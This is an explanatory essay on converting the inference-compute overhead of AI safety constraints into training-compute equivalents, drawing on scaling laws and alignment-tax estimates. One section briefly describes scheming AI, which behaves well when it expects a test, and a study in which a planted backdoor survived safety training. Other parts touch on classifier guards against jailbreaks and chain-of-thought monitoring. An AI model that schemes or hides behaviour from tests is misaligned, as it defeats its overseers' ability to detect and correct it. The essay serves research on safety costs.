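# Converting the inference-time costs of AI safety constraints into training-compute equivalents

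## Training compute, inference compute and the two ways safety can cost

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a query. Some safety measures reduce the capability a model gains from a given amount of training compute. Others leave its capability unchanged but increase the compute needed for each answer. A training-compute equivalent expresses this extra inference compute as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to make up for the constraint.

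### Tokens, parameters and operations

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and current systems have billions of them. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs roughly 2N FLOP to generate each token.

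Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference. After the forward pass produces a prediction, a backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it computes gradients (the direction in which each number should move) for the inputs as well as the weights. The total is 6N FLOP per training token, or 6ND for a model trained on D tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approximation, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses it.

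The larger model in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 series has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a small selection of its sub-networks, so only 49 billion parameters are active for each token. Compute estimates should use the active parameters, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does when estimating the emissions from training published models. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 49 billion × 10,000, or about 10^15 FLOP, roughly a ten-billionth as much.

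Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, accounts for only part of training compute. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate it, and the usual 6N for the update, for a total of about 10N FLOP per token of attempted answer. A rule that lengthens a model's reasoning therefore also increases training compute if developers apply it during reinforcement learning.

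Both approximations leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and that compute grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted term equals the 2N term when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). For a model 8,000 values wide, the 2N rule would capture only half the true compute at 96,000 tokens. Newer designs make the omitted term much smaller. With a million tokens of text in view, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it has more active parameters, so the 2N rule would rank the two models in the wrong order. When attention accounts for a large share of the compute, a safety measure that makes reasoning 20% longer increases compute by more than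 20%.

### Two ways to buy performance

Models improve predictably with more training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls as a power law in training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

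A trained model can also do better by using more compute on each answer, most commonly through a longer chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies. The DeepSeek-V4 series includes a smaller model, Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens. Its pretraining compute works out to about a quarter of the larger model's. A bigger thinking budget made up for this difference on reasoning tasks, where Flash achieved comparable results, but Flash still trailed on knowledge tests and on the more difficult agent tasks, where a model acts over many steps.

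This second route became important with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought well. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared o1 at its high-effort setting with GPT-4o, the older model that Epoch guesses it was built on. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimated that the additional training took probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and judged that spending the same amount on further pretraining would have barely changed the results. Lorica notes that a later model, o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, yet o3's capability score was 149 and GPT-4o's was 127. Pretraining loss misses such gains because it does not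 depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Broader benchmark results are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But none of these comparisons isolates inference compute. OpenAI changed both the training and the length of the answers between GPT-4o and o1, so the jump from 48% to 77% does not establish the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. Experiments that vary the two separately do give such rates, which differ by task.

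### Effective compute

Two developers who spend the same training compute can end up with very different models, because one has better algorithms or better data. Researchers correct for this with the notion of effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by a compute-efficiency gain. If a new method reaches some level of capability with a third of the compute the old method needed, the gain is 3, and a developer using it has in effect three times the budget. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a sense of how fast methods improve. Its base model activates 8 or 16 billion parameters and performs on par with the 49-billion-parameter model of a few months before, partly thanks to better selection of training data. (The saving in training compute depends on the number of tokens as well.)

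The same multiplication works in reverse for a safety method that weakens a model. If a model trained with the method is only as capable as one trained without it on half the compute, effective compute has halved, and the developer must double the real compute to make up the loss. The loss can also be expressed as months of software progress. Epoch's essay offers a guess that better software multiplies effective compute by about ten a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At ten a year, a halving equals three to four months of progress; across the interval, it equals between two months and a year.

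Estimates expressed in months go out of date quickly when the pace of progress changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 the loss (on a logarithmic scale) has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. A multiple of training compute is a steadier unit than a month, but the gain from a method can depend on the scale at which it is measured. Epoch cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A safety penalty measured on small models may likewise be wrong for large ones.

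### A weaker model or a dearer answer

The alignment tax is anything extra a developer must spend or give up to have an aligned AI system, one that acts as its developers intend, rather than an equally useful unaligned one. The reference entry on the forum LessWrong includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a loss of all performance, where alignment is functionally impossible. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, finding the will to accept the tax and doing research to lower it. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, has proposed measuring one form of the tax by the extra inference compute an aligned system needs.

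Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Tax* that safety training can weaken a model. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 examples of harmful questions. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which put the same short piece of reasoning before each refusal, and SafeChain, which contained long chains of thought. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

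| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The safety training took ten minutes on eight processors. Nearly all of the loss was in capability, which a count of the operations used would not measure.

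That loss reflects a crude method more than safety training in general. On another model of the same size, SafeChain lowered the science test score by only one percentage point, though it also removed fewer of the harmful answers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several later attempts to reduce the loss, including freezing the parameters most important to reasoning, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a reward scheme with the same purpose. Model size also matters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the test scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

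Other safety measures leave the model unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic model guarded by two other models. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the answer token by token and can stop it midway. The guarded system refused over 95% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden information, compared with 14% without the guards. The guards added 23.7% to inference compute, an inference overhead of r = 1.237. The underlying model keeps all its abilities, but the system is slightly less useful because refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The overhead also depends on the system's design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes later systems in which a detector that uses very little compute screens the traffic first and passes only doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive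 classifier.

### Why developers want one scale

An AI system is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' aims in order to pursue others later. A schemer would behave well whenever it expected a test, so good test results cannot rule scheming out. Scheming may also be hard to correct once it has arisen. In a pilot experiment, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in models of five sizes as a rough stand-in for scheming. When safety training did not include the behaviour's trigger, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes. Developers therefore have reason to look for training designs that make scheming less likely to arise, or easier to see if it does.

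Suppose one of those designs cuts effective compute by a third, while another preserves capability but forbids shortcuts in the model's reasoning, so that each answer takes 20% more compute. If both reduce risk equally, a developer would prefer the one with the smaller overall burden, but the two figures don't show which that is. The same term can also refer to both kinds of burden. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model reasoning at length can come close to a larger one's capability while its chain of thought is easier to monitor. The paper uses "monitorability tax" to mean the added inference compute in one passage and a slight loss of capability in another.

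Competition makes these costs matter more, because a rival can skip whichever safety measure is more expensive. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes how well a system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. He worries that at least one unaligned AI system will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that aligned systems will not. He adds that the gains may be small, in which case they decide the outcome only where competition is extremely intense. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to implement and do little harm to general capabilities. Kokotajlo's distinctions also show why a single cost figure is of limited use. In a race to be first, a 20% higher running cost may hardly matter, while a training penalty that causes delay may be decisive. In a mature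 market with thin margins, the running cost could matter more.

Training compute is a natural unit for the scale because developers roughly settle it before training begins and, as Epoch AI notes, outsiders can audit it afterwards and compare it across companies. It has to include reinforcement learning, or the scale would miss much of what makes reasoning models capable. Canale's framework already allows one side of the comparison, lost capability, to be measured "as the training compute the drop is worth" at a fixed level of safety. Converting an inference overhead also requires estimating how much additional training would have improved the model as much as the extra operations could have if the developer had been free to use them for better answers.

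## What it means for an inference cost to equal a training cost

Leike's 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring the alignment tax in inference compute. Suppose an unaligned model scores Z on some capability and a more aligned version scores less. Researchers had usually reported the drop in score, but Leike proposed giving the aligned model more inference compute until its score reaches Z. If that takes T% more compute, the alignment tax is T%, and the inference overhead is r = 1 + T/100.

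Leike's two examples use best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and submits the one that a scoring method ranks highest. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to regain its old performance, its compute doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, the tax is 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 use one unit of compute each and 10 use four, for a total of 130 units instead of 100. Leike put this tax at 40% (4 × 10%), but a reader pointed out the error. Leike had counted all four answers as extra, including the one the model would have written anyway.

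In general, if tasks that normally use a share q of inference compute need k times as much, r = 1 + q(k − 1). For example, if the affected tasks are long ones that make up 10% of queries but half of inference compute, best-of-4 gives r = 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, a tax of 150%.

Many papers still express the tax as a drop in score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it. But losing ten points on a mathematics test may be a very different loss from losing ten points on a knowledge test. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax geometrically. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of those lists. The tax rate for a capability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and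 the safety direction, so it is 0 at a right angle and 0.25 at 60 degrees. Researchers could in principle calculate this rate before any safety training, but it measures how much safety and the capability conflict and has no unit of cost.

Leike's measure translates almost directly into money. He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch to a competitor. A far larger tax could be tolerable in other settings, such as when AI systems do the alignment research for each new model. If the compute for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the model without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that share to only 11%.

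### Pricing a change in training compute

The corresponding measure for training is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that improve a finished model, such as prompting it to reason step by step. They calculate it as follows:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
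2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The method assumes that developers train compute-optimally, dividing compute between model size and data so that C is the least compute that achieves p. The result applies only to one family of models, because the relation between compute and performance differs between families.

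The third step is difficult because the model trained with C′ often doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a larger existing model that the improved model could beat. On grade-school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than scaling up to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so the gain was about 9, the ratio of their parameter counts. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score. For o1 and GPT-4o on the GPQA Diamond science questions, this gave a gain of about 9. Very large gains estimated this way may correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out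 because there isn't enough text.

For a safety measure that weakens a model, C′ is smaller than C, and the loss is a factor of C/C′. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia so that knowledge of biology collected in a small set of parameters, which they then set to zero. The model then predicted text on general topics slightly worse than an ordinary model did. They put the difference at a 5% compute penalty (6% in another passage), so C/C′ is about 1.05. A developer would need 5% more compute to recover the loss only if the method is equally inefficient at the slightly larger scale, which is plausible for a small penalty and less so for a large one.

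Davidson and colleagues list the inference cost of each technique separately, but the PaLM example shows why inference and training costs have to be considered together. Step-by-step reasoning increased the compute needed per answer by up to ten times. The larger PaLM model uses about nine times as many operations per token, so the small model with long answers and the large model with short ones needed roughly the same inference compute. The ninefold gain therefore compares two systems with similar inference compute. If both models had used the same compute per token, part of the gain would have come from the extra inference compute spent on longer answers.

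### Deriving the exchange rate

To convert one kind of compute into the other, let performance P depend on both. Write x for the logarithm (base 10) of training compute and y for the logarithm of inference compute per query, so that an increase of 1 in either means ten times the compute. Let a be the slope of P with respect to x, the improvement per order of magnitude of training compute with inference held fixed. Let b be the slope with respect to y, with training held fixed. For small changes:

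ΔP ≈ aΔx + bΔy

The exchange rate is e = b/a, where a is the number of points a test score rises per order of magnitude of training compute and b is the number it rises per order of magnitude of inference compute. If a is 10 and b is 5, e is 0.5, so an order of magnitude of inference compute raises the score as much as half an order of magnitude of training compute.

Now add a safety constraint with overhead r. Each query uses log r orders of magnitude more inference compute. Without the constraint, the developer could have spent this compute on better answers and improved performance by b × log r. To improve performance by the same amount through training, the developer would need Δx = (b/a) × log r = e × log r. Converting from logarithms back to a factor gives the training-compute equivalent:

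10^(e × log r) = r^e

The same formula applies if the developer keeps the inference budget per query fixed. The constraint uses part of that budget, leaving only 1/r of it for the answer. Performance then falls by b × log r, and the developer has to multiply training compute by r^e to restore it.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* relies on the same trade. If β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, then e = β/α. For this purpose, the trade only has to hold near the amounts of compute that developers use.

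The table gives the training equivalents of a 20% inference overhead and a doubling of inference compute at three exchange rates. The highest rate, 1.71, comes from the essay's figures for training a smaller model on more data, which can cut inference compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude while raising training compute by 1.2.

| Exchange rate e | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.41 |
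| 1 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 1.71 | 1.37 | 3.28 |

So a constraint that makes every answer 20% more expensive is worth between 10% and 37% more training compute. Consider again the choice between this constraint and a training method that cuts effective compute by a third. To offset the training method, a developer would have to multiply training compute by 1.5, which is more than the 20% overhead costs at any of the three exchange rates. The order would reverse only if e were above about 2.2. (The total bill also depends on how many queries the model answers.)

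Developers have practical ways to offset an inference overhead with extra training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* lists two methods that raise training compute and lower inference compute at constant performance: training for longer than is compute-optimal, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a more capable one. With either method, the developer could deploy a model that uses less compute per token and use the saving to run the constraint.

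The exchange rate e stays the same if a researcher replaces percentages with some other increasing function of the test score, because both slopes change by the same factor. Estimating e correctly requires comparing large and small models at equal inference compute rather than equal numbers of tokens. A larger model uses more operations per token, so at equal numbers of tokens it has had more inference compute as well as more training. This makes training look more effective than it is and makes the estimate of e too low.

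The training equivalent also depends on which part of training the developer increases. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute, an exchange rate of 2 against that stage alone. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on such scaling as thin. At Ord's rate, a 20% inference overhead is equivalent to 44% more reinforcement learning compute (1.2^2 = 1.44). This raises total training compute by 4.4% if reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the total, or by 22% if it accounts for half. A stated equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the extra training would consist of.

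### Where the formula breaks down

Extra inference compute stops helping at some point. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, plotted benchmark scores against tokens used and found a plateau in every release period. On a plateau b is zero, so e is zero and r^e equals 1 whatever the overhead. The constraint still costs money, but the developer gives up no capability, because the same compute would not have improved the answers.

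At the edge of a plateau, the two ways of deriving r^e give different results. A developer who can add 20% more compute per query loses no capability, because using that compute for more reasoning would not have helped. A developer with a fixed budget has to take the 20% from reasoning that was still useful, and so loses capability. The relevant slope for this second developer is the one on the side of less compute, which may be well above zero.

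Training can also reach a limit where more of it no longer improves performance. In that case, a is zero and the overhead has no training equivalent. Ruiloba Portilla's equal-performance curves are roughly L-shaped and show both limits. More inference compute barely helps along one arm, and more training barely helps along the other. For some tasks, more training barely helps from the start. Davidson and colleagues declined to give a compute-equivalent gain for several systems that let a model do something new, such as controlling laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals, because the model couldn't do the task on its own. When a model has nearly solved a test, both slopes are close to zero, so an estimate of e is the ratio of two very small numbers and mostly reflects noise.

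Large overheads are a further difficulty because r^e assumes that e stays constant across the whole range. Most of the techniques in Epoch AI's table can trade compute over only one or two orders of magnitude. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports overheads beyond that range. Most of the weights in its models are set to zero (in the sparsest models, all but about one in a thousand), which makes it much easier for a person to trace how the model computes an answer. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary ones of comparable capability, in both training and inference. When a constraint adds to both, the combined equivalent is the training factor multiplied by r^e. With e = 1 and both factors at 100, the result is 10,000. Nobody has measured the exchange rate across so wide a range, so this figure mainly indicates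 that the method is impractical for frontier models, as Gao and colleagues also conclude.

### Gross cost, net cost and the baseline

Some constraints improve answers while making them longer. Suppose an unconstrained model scores 70% on a test with its usual inference compute and 74% with 50% more. A rule that the model must spell out its reasoning makes answers 50% longer and gives a score of 72%. The gross overhead, which counts only the change in compute, is a factor of 1.5. The rule lowers the score by two percentage points relative to the unconstrained model with the same compute, although comparing it with the model's old score would show a two-point gain and make the tax look negative.

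The net overhead compares the two systems at equal performance. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the unconstrained model would need √1.5, or about 1.22, times its usual compute to score 72%. The constrained model needs 1.5 times that usual amount, so r = 1.5/1.22, which is also about 1.22. This net figure belongs in r^e because the gross figure would count compute that improved the answers as overhead. If the constrained model had scored 74%, r would have been 1 and the constraint would have added no net overhead. At 76% on the same trend, r would have been about 0.82, a negative tax.

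Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the gains from training and from longer reasoning in real data. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from which he assumed it was built. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points. Ord plotted the reasoning model's trend of score against tokens and found that the older model fell 6 points below it at equal tokens. Training therefore accounted for 6 points of the gain, and reasoning up to 30 times as long accounted for the other 28. On a second mathematics test, 4 points came from training and 45 from longer reasoning. Epoch AI had earlier attributed roughly half the gain to each, but it counted the entire improvement in the version without extended thinking as an effect of training, although that version already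 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

Researchers could apply Ord's procedure to a safety constraint by plotting scores against tokens with and without it. The horizontal distance between the two lines gives the net overhead. In Ord's mathematics example, scores rise 28 points with 30 times the tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so gaining 6 points takes about 2.1 times the tokens. A constraint that lowered the line by 6 points would have an r of about 2.1, even if it did not change the length of answers.

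*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment methods can make models more capable, and cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. Leike reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way, to answers from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests.

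Readers of the essay objected to its baseline. One argued that if the people rating answers had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, the same technique would probably have made the model at least as capable, so the safety part still has a positive cost. Another wanted to compare alignment work with the most cost-effective way of spending the same money on capabilities. The essay's defenders replied that some techniques may be useful enough for developers to adopt for commercial reasons alone, even though safety researchers invented them. That may affect whether developers adopt a method, but the objectors have the better case about the cost of a constraint, because once a technique is known, a competitor can use it without the constraint, and the competitor's system is the relevant comparison.

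When the training budget is fixed, filtering data can improve a model's performance on some tests and reduce it on others. Shilov and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia with the biology articles removed, keeping the number of training steps the same. These models predicted general text better than the unfiltered model did, because compute that would have been used on biology went to other subjects. They did worse on chemistry, medicine and other subjects related to biology.

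A definition of the tax can also leave out a benefit. *SAVeR²* counts any rise in the reasoning score as a tax of zero, whereas Leike allows negative values. Suppose a method raises one test score by three points and lowers another by three. Setting negative taxes to zero before averaging gives a tax of 1.5 points, while averaging first gives zero.

### An overhead on a few queries

The corrected example of best-of-4 on 10% of tasks has r = 1.3, and at an exchange rate of 1 the formula gives a training equivalent of 1.3. But the 30% overhead is an average. Most queries have no overhead, and a few need four times the compute, which is too large an increase for an approximation based on small changes.

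Suppose all queries normally use the same compute and improve at the same rate with more of it, and the developer keeps spending the old amount on each. Only the 10% of queries affected by the constraint get worse. They get a quarter of the compute they need, so the average loss over all queries is 0.1 × log 4 orders of magnitude of useful inference compute. At e = 1, the developer can restore the average score by multiplying training compute by 4^0.1, or about 1.15. This 15% increase is half the 30% average overhead, because performance depends on the logarithm of compute, while the bill depends on compute itself. The difference is negligible for small overheads. If the affected queries needed only 20% more compute, both figures would be about 2%.

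Users may not care about the average score. If the affected 10% of queries are long research tasks and the rest are simple questions, a developer may need to restore performance on the research tasks, which at e = 1 would take four times the training compute. The same constraint adds 30% to the inference bill and is equivalent to a 1.15-fold increase in training compute for the average query, but a fourfold increase for the affected ones.

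## Measured exchange rates between training and inference compute

An early measurement of the exchange rate e came from the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method by which a program learns a game by playing against itself. These programs can use extra inference compute for tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies. Jones took programs saved at various stages of training, let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move, and rated their playing strength. On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the inference compute at equal strength. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, e is 1/1.18, or about 0.85.

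The result surprised Jones because choosing one move takes very little compute compared with training, yet multiplying that compute by 15 had the same effect as multiplying training compute by ten. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. Extra training could replace inference compute only until the search was down to a single position, when there was no more inference compute to save.

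### Estimates for each technique

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) extended the question to language models and compared several techniques. For each technique, Epoch AI lists the largest change it allows in training compute and in inference compute, in orders of magnitude. Dividing the training figure by the inference figure gives e.

| Technique | Training | Inference | e |
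|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

Pruning removes the least important weights from a trained model. Repeated sampling includes best-of-n and other ways of choosing among many answers. Checking answers takes little compute when it can be automated, as with formal proofs or code that must pass tests. The model can then generate answers until one passes, so extra inference compute stays useful over six orders of magnitude, although each order of magnitude replaces only half an order of magnitude of training compute.

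Summaries of this work differ on two of the techniques. One summary of Villalobos puts pruning at 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute for one of inference, so e is 0.7. For tree search, it gives 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training when the program plays badly, and the reverse when it plays well, so e rises from about 0.6 to 1.6 as play improves. The table is consistent with this if each column lists its largest span separately. The ratio of 1.0 would then describe a typical program at best, and could be too high or too low for a particular one.

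Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) draws on both studies to put e between 0.5 and 1. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, counting each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of pretraining compute. His later paper on reinforcement learning says both studies equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a roughly 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, an e of 0.67. The figure for costly checking is close to this, but Jones's result implies only a 225-fold increase (15 × 15).

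Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, which Epoch AI quotes, is that a technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. So e is below 1 for a developer who replaces training with inference and above 1 for a developer who replaces inference with training. Ord's 0.7 applies to the first case, where the developer wants to get more out of an existing model. A developer who has to offset the overhead of a safety constraint is in the second case, so the most relevant figure in the table is the 1.7 for smaller models trained on more data.

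### Averages over a span and rates at a point

The rates in the table are averages over each technique's whole span, but a constraint that adds 20% to inference compute covers only 0.08 orders of magnitude, so it matters how the rate varies within the span. Villalobos and Atkinson ended each span at the point where a further saving in one kind of compute would require an increase in the other six times as large, in orders of magnitude. A span with an average rate of 1.7 can therefore include rates as high as 6.

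For smaller models trained on more data, the rate at each point follows from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and named after their model Chinchilla. It gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs. Training is compute-optimal at about 20 tokens per parameter. Suppose that α and β are both 0.3, which is close to the fitted values, and that a model has ρ times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Making the model 1% smaller saves 1% of inference compute. To bring the loss back down, the developer needs ρ^0.3 percent more data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so it rises by ρ^0.3 − 1 percent, and the exchange rate at that point is

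e = ρ^0.3 − 1

For a compute-optimal model, ρ is 1 and e is zero, so the first reductions in inference compute require almost no extra training compute. Dividing the size of such a model by 1.2 takes 1% more training compute, dividing it by 2 takes 20% more, and dividing it by 5 takes about five times as much. The rate reaches 6 when inference compute has fallen by 0.8 orders of magnitude and training compute has risen by 1.2, which is close to the span in the table.

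Developers of current models have already used much of this span. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, note that Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens and Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion. These come to about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, and the formula gives rates of 1.2 and 2.1. At the second rate, a 20% inference overhead is equivalent to 46% more training compute, while for a compute-optimal model it is equivalent to about 1%. (The calculation treats loss as the measure of performance and assumes that the law still holds so far from the optimum.)

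The exchange rate for repeated sampling changes too. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3, ten attempts raise the chance from 30% to about 97%, so further attempts add little. For p = 0.001, the chance is about 1% after ten attempts, 10% after a hundred and 63% after a thousand. On a test with problems of many difficulties, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of problems, so the score rises fairly steadily until only problems the model can't solve are left.

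Roberts and colleagues capture this by adding a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla law. If the developer increases training compute by adding data, the exchange rate in their formula is

e = (γG/k^γ) / (βB/D^β)

Sampling and training both have diminishing returns, so each additional attempt lowers e and each additional training token raises it. For a model that already samples heavily, further sampling is a weak substitute for training, even if e was high for the first few attempts.

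Roberts and colleagues also show that total compute alone doesn't determine performance. They fitted their law to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters and compared models at equal training and inference compute. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 3,100 training tokens per parameter scored 50%, while the best model with a compute-optimal mix of size and data, which had 455 million parameters, scored 27%. The same inference compute allowed 27 attempts by the small model but only two by the larger one. On each of the eight tasks, the best score came from a smaller model trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. An exchange rate measured on a badly chosen mix of size, data and attempts may therefore mostly reflect that choice. The scores count any correct attempt as a success, which assumes perfect checking, and it is uncertain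 how far the result carries over to frontier systems because none of the models reached a billion parameters.

### Counting tokens or counting operations

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain of thought because in 2023 users either asked for step-by-step reasoning or didn't, so there was no range of compute to measure. Davidson and colleagues found a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many tests, for up to ten times the inference compute. This suggests an e of at least log₁₀ 9, or 0.95. On a puzzle about joining letters, the gain was over 67, which suggests an e of at least 1.8. Gains were smaller on some mathematics tests and on newer models.

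The same calculation gives at least 0.6 for a system in which a second model rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem (a gain above 26 for 200 times the inference compute). It gives at least 0.5 for LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions and learns from failed attempts (a gain above 10 for about 80 times).

These minimums ignore the larger model's higher compute per token. In the PaLM example of step-by-step reasoning, accounting for it gives the two systems about the same inference compute, so the comparison gives no reliable exchange rate. The estimate for candidate solutions is easier to correct. If the larger model has 26 times the parameters, the smaller one uses only 200/26, or 7.7, times as much inference compute as the larger one. This raises the minimum for e from 0.6 to log 26 / log 7.7, or 1.6.

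The best-known recent estimate, by Ruiloba Portilla, has the same problem. It compares public results on the GPQA Diamond science questions for models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens per run of the test, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. In tokens, e is therefore about 0.9 instead of 0.7.

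Larger models use more operations per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they do in compute-optimal training, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller model then uses 14.4 times the tokens but only about 4.5 times the FLOP. That is 0.66 orders of magnitude, so e rises to 1.5. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed size difference.

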